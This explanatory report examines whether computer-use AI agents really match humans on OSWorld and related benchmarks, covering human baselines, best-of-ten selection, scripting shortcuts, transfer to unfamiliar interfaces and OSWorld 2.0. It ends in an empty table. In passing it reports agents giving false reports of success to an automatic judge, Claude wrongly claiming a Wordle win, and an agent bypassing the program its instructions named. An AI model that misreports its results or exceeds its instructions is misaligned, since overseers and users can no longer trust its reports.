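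The broad forecasts did much worse. The premise of the 2024 market and Ngo's prediction were both far too optimistic, whereas the survey's respondents, though very optimistic about AI, underestimated how fast the OSWorld score would rise. An agent can score well on OSWorld even if it can't use one of the programs, because it can make up the points on other tasks, and developers know which tasks to work on. The forecasts by Douglas and Bricken for the end of 2026, and by Patel for 2028, are about whole jobs such as taxes, so the 2025 OSWorld scores can't show whether they are right.

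## Whether passing the OSWorld human score means matching humans

Forecasters and companies treated the human score on OSWorld, 72.36%, as the threshold agents had to pass. When an agent reached 72.6% in December 2025, Simular announced that the agent "Outperforms Humans". That claim is only as reliable as the human score, which comes from one group of students in one study.

### How the students scored 72.36%

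Xie and colleagues had the computer science students, who were new to the programs, attempt all 369 tasks. The researchers give the results as percentages, but each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks:

| Group of tasks | Tasks | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.00% |
| LibreOffice | 117 | 84 | 71.79% |
| Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird | 78 | 55 | 70.51% |
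| VS Code and GIMP | 49 | 36 | 73.47% |
| Several programs | 101 | 74 | 73.27% |
| All | 369 | 267 | 72.36% |

The OSWorld human score seems to come from one counted attempt per task, with 267 successes and 102 failures. A second group of students would probably have scored a little higher or lower.

The median task took the students under two minutes, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Tasks that took longer than three minutes make up about 30% of the benchmark. The students failed half of these, which accounts for more than half of all their failures.

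Xie and colleagues observed that people often made careless mistakes. They also found that some tasks were harder for people than for agents, such as recording the processor's activity for 30 seconds, which an agent can do with a command. They don't count how many failures had each cause. Epoch AI assumes that ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks all contributed.

Unfamiliar software probably contributed too, especially on the slow tasks. If experienced users passed those tasks 81% of the time, as the students did on tasks that took one to three minutes, the human score would rise by about 9.5 points, to 82%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has tested experienced users on OSWorld.

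### Corrected tasks, old human score

XLANG Lab kept the old human score when it corrected the benchmark in July 2025. Abhyankar and colleagues had written out by hand the actions a person would take on all 369 tasks, but they did this to measure how efficiently agents work, so their dataset doesn't provide a new human success rate either. The December 2025 comparison therefore used the corrected grading scripts for the agent and the old ones for the students.

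Some of the corrections would have helped the students. The new checks accept a range of colours when a task asks for a purple background, and more than one way of joining two tables when the instruction doesn't explain what to do with the header rows. A student who made a sensible choice in 2024 may have failed a task that an agent later passed with the same choice.

Just two more successes would have given the students 269 out of 369, or 72.9%, above the agent's score in December 2025. If one in five of their 102 failures came from faults that XLANG Lab has since repaired, their score on the corrected tasks would be about 77.8%.

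Some of the changes put agents at a disadvantage. After the students had finished, some websites began to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab replaced some of these sites and sent agents to others through a proxy server, but it couldn't restore the websites to how they were in early 2024.

The students also attempted all 369 tasks, while most agents skip the eight that need Google Drive. On the other 361, the students scored between 71.7% (if they passed all eight) and 74.0% (if they failed all eight). The agent's 72.6% falls within that range, so it may not have scored higher than the students on the tasks they both attempted.

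### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld when the best agents were scoring close to 70%. One of the two reviewers judged whether each task could be done with a terminal alone, whether scripts could replace much of the mouse work, and whether the task had a serious error. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are informed estimates.

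| Finding | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal is enough | About 15% | Force a frozen word processor to quit from the command line |
| Scripts can replace much of the GUI work | A further 30% | Fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it |
| The task has a serious error | About 10% | Search for a rental car, where the check requires a noon pickup that the instruction doesn't mention |
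| The task relies on live web data | About 10% | Find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend |

The errors can raise or lower a score. The car rental check is too strict, while the check for a spreadsheet task is too lax. The agent has to zoom out a little from 260%, and the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In a third task, the agent has to calculate a median price. The answer key gives 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that calculates the median correctly will fail. Epoch AI considers an error rate of 10% normal for an AI benchmark.

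Web tasks can break when a website changes. The hotel task's script looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible for any agent to pass.

The task instructions have also changed. Epoch AI reports that the July 2025 release updated most of them, in addition to the 10% that changed later. That report is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's claim that it mainly edited the checking scripts. On either account, some agents worked from clearer instructions than the students did.

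Many instructions are still unclear. In one task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" to the right on slide 3 of a presentation, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box across the slide or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes are grouped into a single object, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only the box at the top.

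One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought this made the task impossible to interpret. The other correctly guessed that the agent should leave every box in place and align only the text in the top box of each group. An agent that moves the boxes to the right, centre and left fails the task, even though it has shown that it can use the program.

This kind of guesswork is realistic. One reviewer recalled a former manager who gave vague instructions about slides and was then upset with the result. But the reviewers also noticed that people who knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction hopelessly ambiguous. This put the students at a disadvantage, because they were newcomers. A language model that has read thousands of questions about presentations may be better at guessing what the task writer meant, even if it is no better at using the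 mouse.

Students passed 72% of the tasks, so ambiguity could have caused human failures on at most the other 28%. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of all the tasks, but the share could be higher because students could guess correctly on an ambiguous task, as one of the reviewers did.

### A lead of less than one task

On 361 tasks, the gap between 72.6% and 72.36% is 0.87 of a task. To judge whether such a gap means anything, one can treat the tasks as a random sample of the many similar tasks that OSWorld's creators could have chosen. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks it is:

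√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.726 × 0.274 / 361) ≈ 0.0235

The agent's score has a standard error of about 2.35 percentage points, roughly ten times its lead over the human score. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 77%. The human score also has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points.

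The agent's lead is too small to show that it outperforms the students, even in a task-by-task comparison. Such a comparison would usually be more precise, because the students and the agent worked on mostly the same tasks and a hard sample would lower both scores. But even if their results differed on only one task, the whole claim would depend on that task, and its result could have been different.

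Agents' scores also vary from one run to the next. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of five versions of an agent built on GPT-5.4 three times on the 361 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same version differed by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Choosing from ten attempts should reduce this variation, but the December lead was so small that a repeat could easily have reversed it.

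The same uncertainty weakens the opposite claim. The best single-attempt score at the end of 2025 was UiPath's 67.1%, 5.3 points below the human score. The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Agents were probably still slightly behind newcomers at the 2025 deadline, but the scores alone can't rule out that they were level. (If the agent failed mostly the same tasks as the students, the gap would be harder to attribute to chance, and a task-by-task comparison could show this.)

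An agent needs to score roughly 79% for its lead over the students to exceed two standard errors. Holo3 passed that mark in April 2026, scoring 80.4% with one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% is more than four standard errors above the human score, and the top score of 90.2% is more than six, so chance in the choice of tasks can't explain these leads.

The human score is also outdated, which a standard error doesn't account for, but this probably can't explain these leads either. The corrections would have to turn about 50 of the students' 102 failures into successes to bring them up to 86.0%, and about 66 to bring them up to 90.2%. So many changed results seem unlikely, even though the revision fixed more than 300 problems. These scores are therefore good evidence that agents now complete short desktop tasks more often than newcomers do, but they came in 2026, after both deadlines.

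### Ten attempts against one

The agent that scored 72.6% had ten attempts at every task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* how Simular's system ran the Agent S3 scaffold five times with GPT-5 and five times with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus then compared the screenshots before and after each action, using a marker where the agent had clicked and an enlarged view of the result, and wrote a short account of what had changed during each attempt. GPT-5 read all ten accounts, along with the first and last screenshots, and picked one attempt to submit.

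More attempts help most when an agent sometimes succeeds. If the agent has probability *p* of passing a task each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten passes is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

An agent that passes a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it at least once in ten attempts, but extra attempts don't help an agent that always fails.

The selector also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is hard. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt scored 49.8% on average. Choosing among ten attempts raised this to 60.2% with Simular's selector, but only to 50.4% with an alternative that graded each attempt separately. Most of the benefit therefore came from judging the finished attempts well, a skill Claude lacked when it wrongly claimed to have won at Wordle.

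The students didn't get ten fresh copies of the machine and someone to choose the best result. They could correct mistakes as they went, and some evidently kept trying for a long time, but an agent can also do that within a single attempt. A fair human equivalent would be ten students working separately on each task, with a judge who picked the best result without seeing the checking script. Nobody has run this test, but the group would almost certainly score well above 72%, because some students would avoid the careless mistakes that others made.

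Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues introduced the method because single attempts are unreliable. They write that the same agent often succeeds at a task once and fails "catastrophically" the next time. That inconsistency is hard to reconcile with Simular's description of the result as "human-like reliability". The 72.6% score shows what a company could get from late-2025 models if it could pay for ten attempts at each task and use only one.

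### Whether a script counts as using a GUI

Simular's Agent S3 can also write code. At each step, it decides whether to use the mouse and keyboard or call a coding agent, which writes and runs scripts until it finishes or reaches a limit. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues added the coding agent because editing a file with a program often works better than clicking through the same changes.

An agent can still use code without a coding tool. In a task that required collecting contact details from a set of documents into a table, Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling data and spreadsheets, although its scaffold had no coding tool.

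An experiment by Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, shows that an OSWorld score can depend little on sight and mouse work. They gave GPT-5.4 three ways to operate a computer: running code, using the accessibility tree to read the elements on the screen and activate them by name, and looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. They then removed some of these abilities and ran each version three times.

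| What the agent could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Code, accessibility tree, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard | 65.6% |
| Code and accessibility tree | 66.1% |
| Code, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard | 62.8% |

Without screenshots or a mouse, the agent scored half a point higher, which is well within the variation between runs. An agent can therefore complete about two thirds of OSWorld's tasks without screenshots, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an agent can navigate a screen as people do.

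An agent that activates a "Save" button by name is still using the program's interface. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version with code alone, so their experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do without access to the interface. The result also might not hold for software with a poor accessibility tree.

Agents also differ in how often they use the screen when they have a choice. With all three options available, Gemini 3.8 Flash took screenshots or used the mouse and keyboard on 275 of the 361 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on only 158 but scored higher, with 71.6% against 67.6%.

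Wang and colleagues defend this, arguing that screenshots and mouse clicks force an agent to work like a person even though computers already offer faster and more precise ways to do the same thing. People take shortcuts too. An office worker who writes a spreadsheet formula instead of filling in 100 cells by hand hasn't cheated, and the students could have opened a terminal on the same machine. OSWorld's creators deliberately included command-line work, and Epoch AI considers the terminal tasks appropriate for a test of computer use in general.

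Jia and colleagues call it "inherently unfair" to compare an agent that can call software tools with one that can use only the GUI. They found that their set of tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks (69%) substantially more efficient. Epoch AI thought a smaller share, 45%, could be done mostly with a terminal or scripts. The shares differ because a tool can save time on a task without replacing the GUI.

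Both views are reasonable, depending on the question. Scripts should count when the question is whether AI can do a person's computer tasks, because someone who wants a finished spreadsheet has little reason to care whether the agent clicked or wrote a script. They shouldn't count for the Manifold user's question about "an arbitrary GUI", because some programs can only be used through their GUI. Scripts also shouldn't count when the instructions name the program to use, as they did for the agent that bypassed GIMP to cut a video.

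OSWorld scores still say something about the narrower question. Suppose that an agent passes every one of the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI thought needed little or no GUI work. The lowest success rate it could then have on the other 55% is:

(overall score − 45%) / 55%

For the 72.6% score from December 2025, this gives a minimum of about 50%, so an agent could have matched the students' overall score while failing half of the tasks that depend on the GUI. The minimum is about 75% for Claude Fable 5's 86.0% and about 82% for the top score of 90.2%. The students scored between 70% and 75% in every group of programs, so they probably did about as well on the GUI tasks as on the rest. The best agents of 2026 therefore seem to have at least matched newcomers even on the tasks that are hardest to script.

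The weak point in this calculation is Epoch AI's 45%. Its reviewers judged what a terminal and Python scripts could replace, but the top-scoring agent came out months later and could run code. If newer models can script more of the benchmark, the guaranteed success rate on the rest falls. If 60% of the tasks were open to scripts, a score of 90.2% would guarantee only about 76% on the rest, and a score of 86.0% would guarantee 65%, which is below what the students achieved.

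## Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar interfaces

The students who set OSWorld's human score had never used the programs before, but the agents that later beat that score may well have used them in training. Developers had known the tasks since April 2024 and could give their models unlimited practice. An agent can therefore beat the students on OSWorld and still do worse than they would in a program new to both.

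### What "arbitrary" has to mean

For the forecast about "an arbitrary GUI", it makes sense to call an interface arbitrary if nobody trained the agent on that software or gave it special instructions or tools for it. The agent can still use general knowledge, just as a person opening a new program has seen menus before. For a language model, that knowledge may include the program's manual.

OSWorld can't test whether an agent's skill carries over to unfamiliar interfaces, because its nine applications are all familiar. An agent that has learned to find its way around new programs and one that has only practised on those nine could both score 86%. OSWorld also presents every task in one fixed form, as *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) points out, so an agent never has to cope with a button that has moved or a request in different words.

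It's hard to know which interfaces are unfamiliar to a commercial model, because companies rarely list all the software they train on. Researchers have used substitutes for unfamiliar interfaces, such as a wider range of websites, tasks that users make up, another operating system, or a known website with a new layout. None of these is guaranteed to be new to the agent, but each is further from the programs that developers have had most reason to train it on.

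### A wider range of websites

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tasks were too easy. Su, a coauthor, had previously argued that websites hide many of their rules. The team built a simple program that only searched Google and looked for the answer behind one of the links, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. The automatic judge also passed too many attempts, partly because it accepted agents' false reports of success.

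Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. Agents started on the right site and were told not to use Google Search, and at least two people judged every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, from early 2024. The simple search program completed only 22% of a sample of these tasks.

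Because the tasks were harder and the judging was stricter, the drop from about 90% to 61% doesn't measure how much agents struggle with unfamiliar websites. On tasks that took a person no more than five steps, Claude succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%, so both could usually complete short tasks on a new site. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. But it also missed features that only some websites have, a mistake one would expect on an unfamiliar interface.

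A year later, the scores on Online-Mind2Web looked much like the old scores on WebVoyager. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for an agent that saw only screenshots. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking includes a score of 97.0% from the company Browser Use, but warns that developers used different judges. A lenient judge can add many points. Operator's score rose from 61.3% to 71.8% when Xue and colleagues let GPT-4o judge its attempts.

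Independent tests had given much lower results. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models in two scaffolds, and the best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scored 42.3%. Operator had scored well above that six months earlier, so the scaffolds may have held the models back. The project has paused tests of new models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page. Still, two developers with scores of about 90% have published their results on all 300 tasks for anyone to check, so the improvement is probably mostly real.

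Even an agent with a perfect score would be untested on many websites, because Xue and colleagues chose popular ones and removed those protected by CAPTCHAs. A town council's page for parking permits might be harder for an agent than a large shop's site, because the model has probably seen fewer pages like it. The list of sites has also been public since April 2025, so developers can practise on them.

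An average can also hide a website that an agent can barely use. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) gives success rates for six agents on ten kinds of website:

| Agent | Highest success rate | Lowest success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 93.3% (chat) | 77.8% (questions and answers) | 15.5 points |
| OpenAI's agent | 91.1% (jobs) | 66.7% (housing) | 24.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.9% (food) | 25.6% (housing) | 48.3 points |
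| Fara | 63.9% (food) | 13.3% (housing) | 50.6 points |
| GUI-Owl | 67.2% (food) | 10.6% (calendar) | 56.6 points |
| UI-TARS | 71.1% (mail) | 8.9% (accommodation) | 62.2 points |

UI-TARS could handle email but usually failed to book a room. Claude and OpenAI's agent performed much more consistently across sites. This supports the optimists' view that general models carry their skills over to new interfaces better than models trained mainly to operate screens, although the specialised models also tend to be much smaller. If "arbitrary" means "any", the lowest success rate matters more than the average, and even Claude failed more than a fifth of the tasks on its worst site.

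### Tasks that users make up

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write their own tasks, so developers can't practise on them in advance. A user picks a Windows or Linux machine, opens programs or uploads files, and types a request. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, chooses the better attempt and marks whether each was correct. The team is mostly from the University of Hong Kong and includes Xie, OSWorld's lead author.

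After removing unsuitable entries, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents. The best success rate was 52.3%. Four of the agents also have scores from XLANG Lab's tests on OSWorld-Verified, which makes it possible to compare the two:

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Users' own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 52.3% |
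| Operator | 31.3% | 37.4% |

The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did better on users' tasks than on OSWorld, so these tasks can't have been harder for every agent. CoACT-1, the scaffold that led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, was 17 points ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet on the benchmark but 10 points behind on users' tasks. It had only 110 votes, so its success rate has a standard error of about 4.7 points and the size of the new gap is uncertain. But the 27-point change is too large to be due to chance.

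Wang and colleagues explain that CoACT-1 often wrote code when it should have used the mouse. It did well on technical jobs such as debugging, but on everyday requests it tended to choose the wrong tool, and the resulting errors didn't appear on the screen. Its successful attempts averaged only about three steps, which suggests that it was good at a narrow set of problems that code can solve quickly.

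The researchers also compared tasks that resemble OSWorld's with tasks that don't. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 requests into the two groups, checked the result by hand, and ranked the agents separately in each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both, but UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resemble OSWorld's than on the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks often overestimate agents.

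The rankings alone can't show this. They come from a model that gives every agent a strength β, estimated from the votes. The probability that users prefer agent A to agent B is:

e^β(A) / (e^β(A) + e^β(B))

Adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the probability unchanged, so the rankings would stay the same if every agent became equally worse on unfamiliar tasks. If only some agents improved, the order could change without any agent getting worse. The shift for UI-TARS-1.5 therefore shows that it did better relative to its rivals on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, but not how much its own performance fell. *CoArena* (2026), a newer arena, also asks users to choose blind between two agents, so rankings based on those choices have the same limitation.

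Unlike benchmark tasks, users' requests are also short, about 17 words on average, and often leave out details such as where a file is. Some agents guessed and made things worse, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Operator were good at asking for what was missing. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Handling vague requests is a fair part of using a computer for someone else, but it has little to do with the interface, so a failed request in the arena isn't always a failure to navigate an unfamiliar program. Other failures clearly were about control, as when agents scrolled badly, clicked on things that weren't buttons, or added new text to a field instead of replacing the old text, much as Claude did with its rejected Wordle guesses.

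### Moving to a Mac

People who know one desktop system can usually get by on another. OSWorld runs on Linux, while *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications, including Notes, Keynote and Calendar. The researchers ran 16 models with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and also ran eight of them in two scaffolds, Agent S3 and OpenClaw. Simular had used Agent S3 for its OSWorld record. OpenClaw can run commands and comes with a library of ready-made recipes, such as one for managing reminders through a command-line tool (Help Net Security, *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents*).

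By the definition above, a recipe is a kind of preparation for a particular program, so Fu and colleagues separated the tasks that had one from those that didn't. (They left out unclear cases.) These are the results for the two models with the highest scores on the bare setup:

| Model and setup | All tasks | Tasks with a recipe | Tasks without a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, bare | 39.2% | 55.9% | 16.2% |
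| Claude Opus 4.6, Agent S3 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 73.7% | 89.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, bare | 58.4% | 67.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, Agent S3 | 58.9% | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.7% | 77.9% | 33.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its recipes. GPT-5.4's results fit this well. OpenClaw raised the model's score by about 10 points on tasks with a recipe and lowered it by about 12 on tasks without one. Five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with the bare setup on tasks without recipes.

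But only one of those five cases, GPT-5.4, is a clear example. Two of the other models couldn't operate OpenClaw at all and scored zero, and for the remaining two the difference was less than three points. OpenClaw added 33.5 points to Claude's score on tasks with a recipe and 29.4 points on tasks without one, so Help Net Security's claim that the scaffold "lost its edge completely" on new tasks is wrong for the model behind the headline score. Claude's lead with OpenClaw disappeared only in comparison with Agent S3, which has no recipes.

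The tasks without recipes also seem to have been harder. Claude on the bare setup had no recipes for either group, yet it scored 55.9% on the tasks that had recipes in OpenClaw and 16.2% on those that didn't. So the fall from 89.4% to 45.6% with OpenClaw can't all be due to missing recipes. Perhaps people write recipes for common, simple chores first.

The bare setup matches the forecast most closely because it makes an agent use the Mac through its screen. GPT-5.4 scored 58.4% in that setup, well below the 75.0% that OpenAI reported on OSWorld-Verified. The tasks differ, and the main results include no human score to show whether people also find the Mac tasks harder. Still, the gap is some evidence that GPT-5.4 does worse on a different desktop than its OSWorld score suggested.

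Fu and colleagues also measured consistency over four attempts at each task. Claude with OpenClaw succeeded at least once on 85.2% of tasks but all four times on only 58.6%. GPT-5.4 was less consistent, at 82.8% and 38.5%. If Claude had had a 73.7% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded at least once on nearly all of them and all four times on only about 30%. Instead, its success varied by task, with some tasks it could nearly always do and others it could never do.

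These figures may also show how well agents cope with small changes to a task. Fu and colleagues wrote 169 original tasks and produced four versions of each, 676 in all, varying the wording and details such as names and dates. The paper doesn't say so, but the four "attempts" are probably these four versions, because every published percentage for the attempts corresponds to a whole number out of 169. If so, Claude completed every version of 99 tasks, no version of 25, and some but not all versions of the other 45. Results therefore differed between versions for about a quarter of the tasks, though some might have differed on an exact repeat too.

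### Small buttons in professional software

Professional programs fill a large screen with small icons, many of which an outsider wouldn't recognize. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests grounding in such software, including tools for programming, video editing, engineering design and data analysis. A model receives a high-resolution screenshot and an instruction and has to locate the element the instruction refers to.

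*AutoFocus* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024, found only 0.8% of the targets and almost none of the icons. ScreenSeekeR, an early method that used GPT-4o as a planner for a small grounding model, scored 48.1% in a comparison in *MHVF* (2026). The same comparison lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 when it could crop the screenshot in stages to look more closely. The highest score in *GroundingPI* (2026) is 93.17% for "Astra", presumably GPT-6 Astra.

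The complaint about poor aim from early 2024 is therefore mostly out of date, even for specialised software. What remains can still matter over a long sequence. If an agent hits 93.17% of its targets and can't correct a miss, the chance of ten accurate clicks in a row is:

0.9317¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

Real agents can check the screen and try again, so they should do better than this. But they also need to know which button to press, and ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test that because it gives the model an instruction for a single target. A person who opens an engineering program for the first time may not know which tool to look for. A high score shows that an agent can find a control in unfamiliar software when told what to look for, but not that it understands the software.

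### The same website with a new layout

The most direct test changes only the interface. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most of them modelled on different periods of the web. One old design puts the search box at the bottom of the page, and another shows long articles without a table of contents. The 231 goals and the information on the sites stay the same, so any difference in scores between designs must come from the design or from chance.

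Image-based agents were vulnerable to these changes. Agents that read the page's text coped better, but became brittle after training on a single design. Training on several designs helped. The small model Qwen-3 4B improved from 20.4% to 37.7% with the researchers' method, which used examples from all the versions. Ishmam and Marino tested only open-source agents, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones. But they are good evidence that training on one version of a website can teach an agent that version instead of a general skill.

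A familiar interface can also become briefly unfamiliar, for instance when a pop-up covers part of it. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine everyday disruptions to OSWorld's tasks, such as overlapping windows, a different screen resolution or a lost network connection. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model, sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in full view. When the network was down, it kept trying as if nothing were wrong.

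*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on web and mobile tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance, from delayed loading to misleading labels. It counted a task as solved if an agent completed it at least once in three tries. All seven agents solved fewer tasks when the disturbances were present, with relative drops of between 13.8% and 78.6%. An agent that solved 80% of the undisturbed tasks would solve about 69% after the smallest drop and about 17% after the largest.

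Six of the seven agents used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the other used Claude Opus 4.8, so the scaffold probably explains much of the difference between them. This suggests that better engineering could prevent some of these failures. Agents also had only ten steps for each task, so one that spent two steps closing a pop-up might run out before it finished. With a higher limit, some interruptions might only slow agents down, which is mostly what they do to people.

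Software designers could also make interfaces easier for agents to use. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that agents still struggle with interfaces they haven't seen and recommends stable layouts, consistent controls and instructions written for agents. These changes would be useful, but an interface designed to suit agents is no longer a fair example of an arbitrary one.

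### How quickly the gaps close

Developers support their claims of broad ability mainly with benchmark scores. OpenAI illustrated GPT-5.4's "performance and flexibility" with results on OSWorld-Verified, Online-Mind2Web and WebArena-Verified, a version of the older WebArena benchmark. Compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 gained 27.7 points on the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 1.9 on WebArena-Verified, where it scored 67.3%. If the desktop gain reflected a general skill with interfaces, one would expect more of it to carry over to websites, although the web tasks may have had other bottlenecks.

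Alibaba makes a broader claim for its agent in the title of *Qwen-CUA: Native Computer Use for (almost) Everything* (2026). Using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, Qwen-CUA scored 69.2% on MacAgentBench, about 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 had scored two months earlier. Alibaba ran the test itself, on physical Macs instead of virtual ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Qwen-CUA completed 81.0% of the multimedia tasks but 58.6% of those that combined several applications.

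Optimists can point to this as part of a pattern:

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 61.3% (April 2025) | 92.8% (March 2026, self-reported) |
| MacAgentBench, bare setup | 58.4% (June 2026) | 69.2% (August 2026, self-reported) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 48.1% (ScreenSeekeR) | 93.2% (September 2026) |

Each time researchers found a kind of interface that agents handled badly, newer models improved quickly. If this continues, few common interfaces should remain difficult for long. However, the tests may no longer have been unfamiliar when the newer models were tested. Fu and colleagues published their tasks, scripts and recordings of agents at work, and acknowledge that others could use the recordings to tune an agent to the benchmark. We therefore can't tell from the later scores whether a model has become better at new interfaces or has practised on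 the ones in the tests.

The early scores are more informative about unfamiliar software because developers had no chance to prepare for the specific tasks. They also improved less than scores on existing tests. The best agent completed 61% of Online-Mind2Web when it appeared in April 2025, and the best bare agent completed 58% of MacAgentBench 14 months later. The tasks may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that progress stopped, but it does make rapid gains on existing tests weak evidence for equally rapid gains on new ones.

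The evidence suggests that agents' skill did not carry over to unfamiliar interfaces by the 2025 deadline. The best agents in Wang and colleagues' arena, which were 2025 models, failed almost half of users' requests. It's less clear how people would have done, because nobody gave the same requests to someone who had never used the programs.

People are also slow in new software. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) had a casual Windows user attempt the benchmark's tasks without help or internet access. The participant found VLC the hardest program, followed by VS Code and LibreOffice Calc. Calc tasks took some of the highest numbers of steps, but the participant succeeded at them more often than at most others, so Calc's difficulty led to extra effort rather than failure. A single participant can't establish a general rule, but agents that get stuck in a changed layout seem to fail differently.

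Most people would also look for help with an unfamiliar interface, as Bricken pointed out. An agent that searches for instructions or works out its own recipe during the task is doing much the same thing, so this should count as skill with an unfamiliar interface. A recipe that the developer wrote in advance shouldn't count, because it helps with only one program.

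## Whether agents stay reliable on long tasks

Almost all the scores so far come from tasks that a person can finish in minutes. An agent that navigates a new program for two minutes may still lose track of a job that takes all morning, such as the tax preparation in the forecasts by Douglas and Patel. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, tests agents on these longer jobs.

### What the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 involve

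Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in a paper of the same name. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent has to read a guide to the rules for travel expenses and file a claim on an old-fashioned reimbursement website. It has to match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and fill in employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent has to do, and it can resolve one inconsistency in the records only by asking the user.

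A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. They built their own copies of 31 websites, which avoids one weakness of the original OSWorld because the copies can't change or block the agent. A language model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a keystroke) per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

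Two annotators timed each task, and two people completed each one to confirm that it was possible. But the main results include no human success rate, so the score that would match a person is unknown. It could be well below 100%, since the students often failed the slower tasks in the original OSWorld. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast agents work, says that agents have passed human performance on many benchmarks, "including difficult long-horizon tasks", but there is no human score on OSWorld 2.0 to support this.

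### Two scores that are easy to confuse

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, and a script checks the machine's final state against all of them. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. Language models judge what a script can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and their judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

Epoch AI notes that the checkpoints carry different weights. Let *cᵢⱼ* be 1 if the agent passes check *j* of task *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *wᵢⱼ* be the weight of that check, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. For *n* tasks, the two scores are:

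partial score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* *cᵢⱼ*

full-completion score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *cᵢⱼ*

The product in the second line is 1 if every check passes and 0 if any check fails. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checks, its partial score would be about 97% and its full-completion score about 44%.

The launch scores come from Yuan and colleagues. The later scores come from the late November 2026 version of a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project. All agents had a limit of 500 steps.

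| Agent | Listed | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
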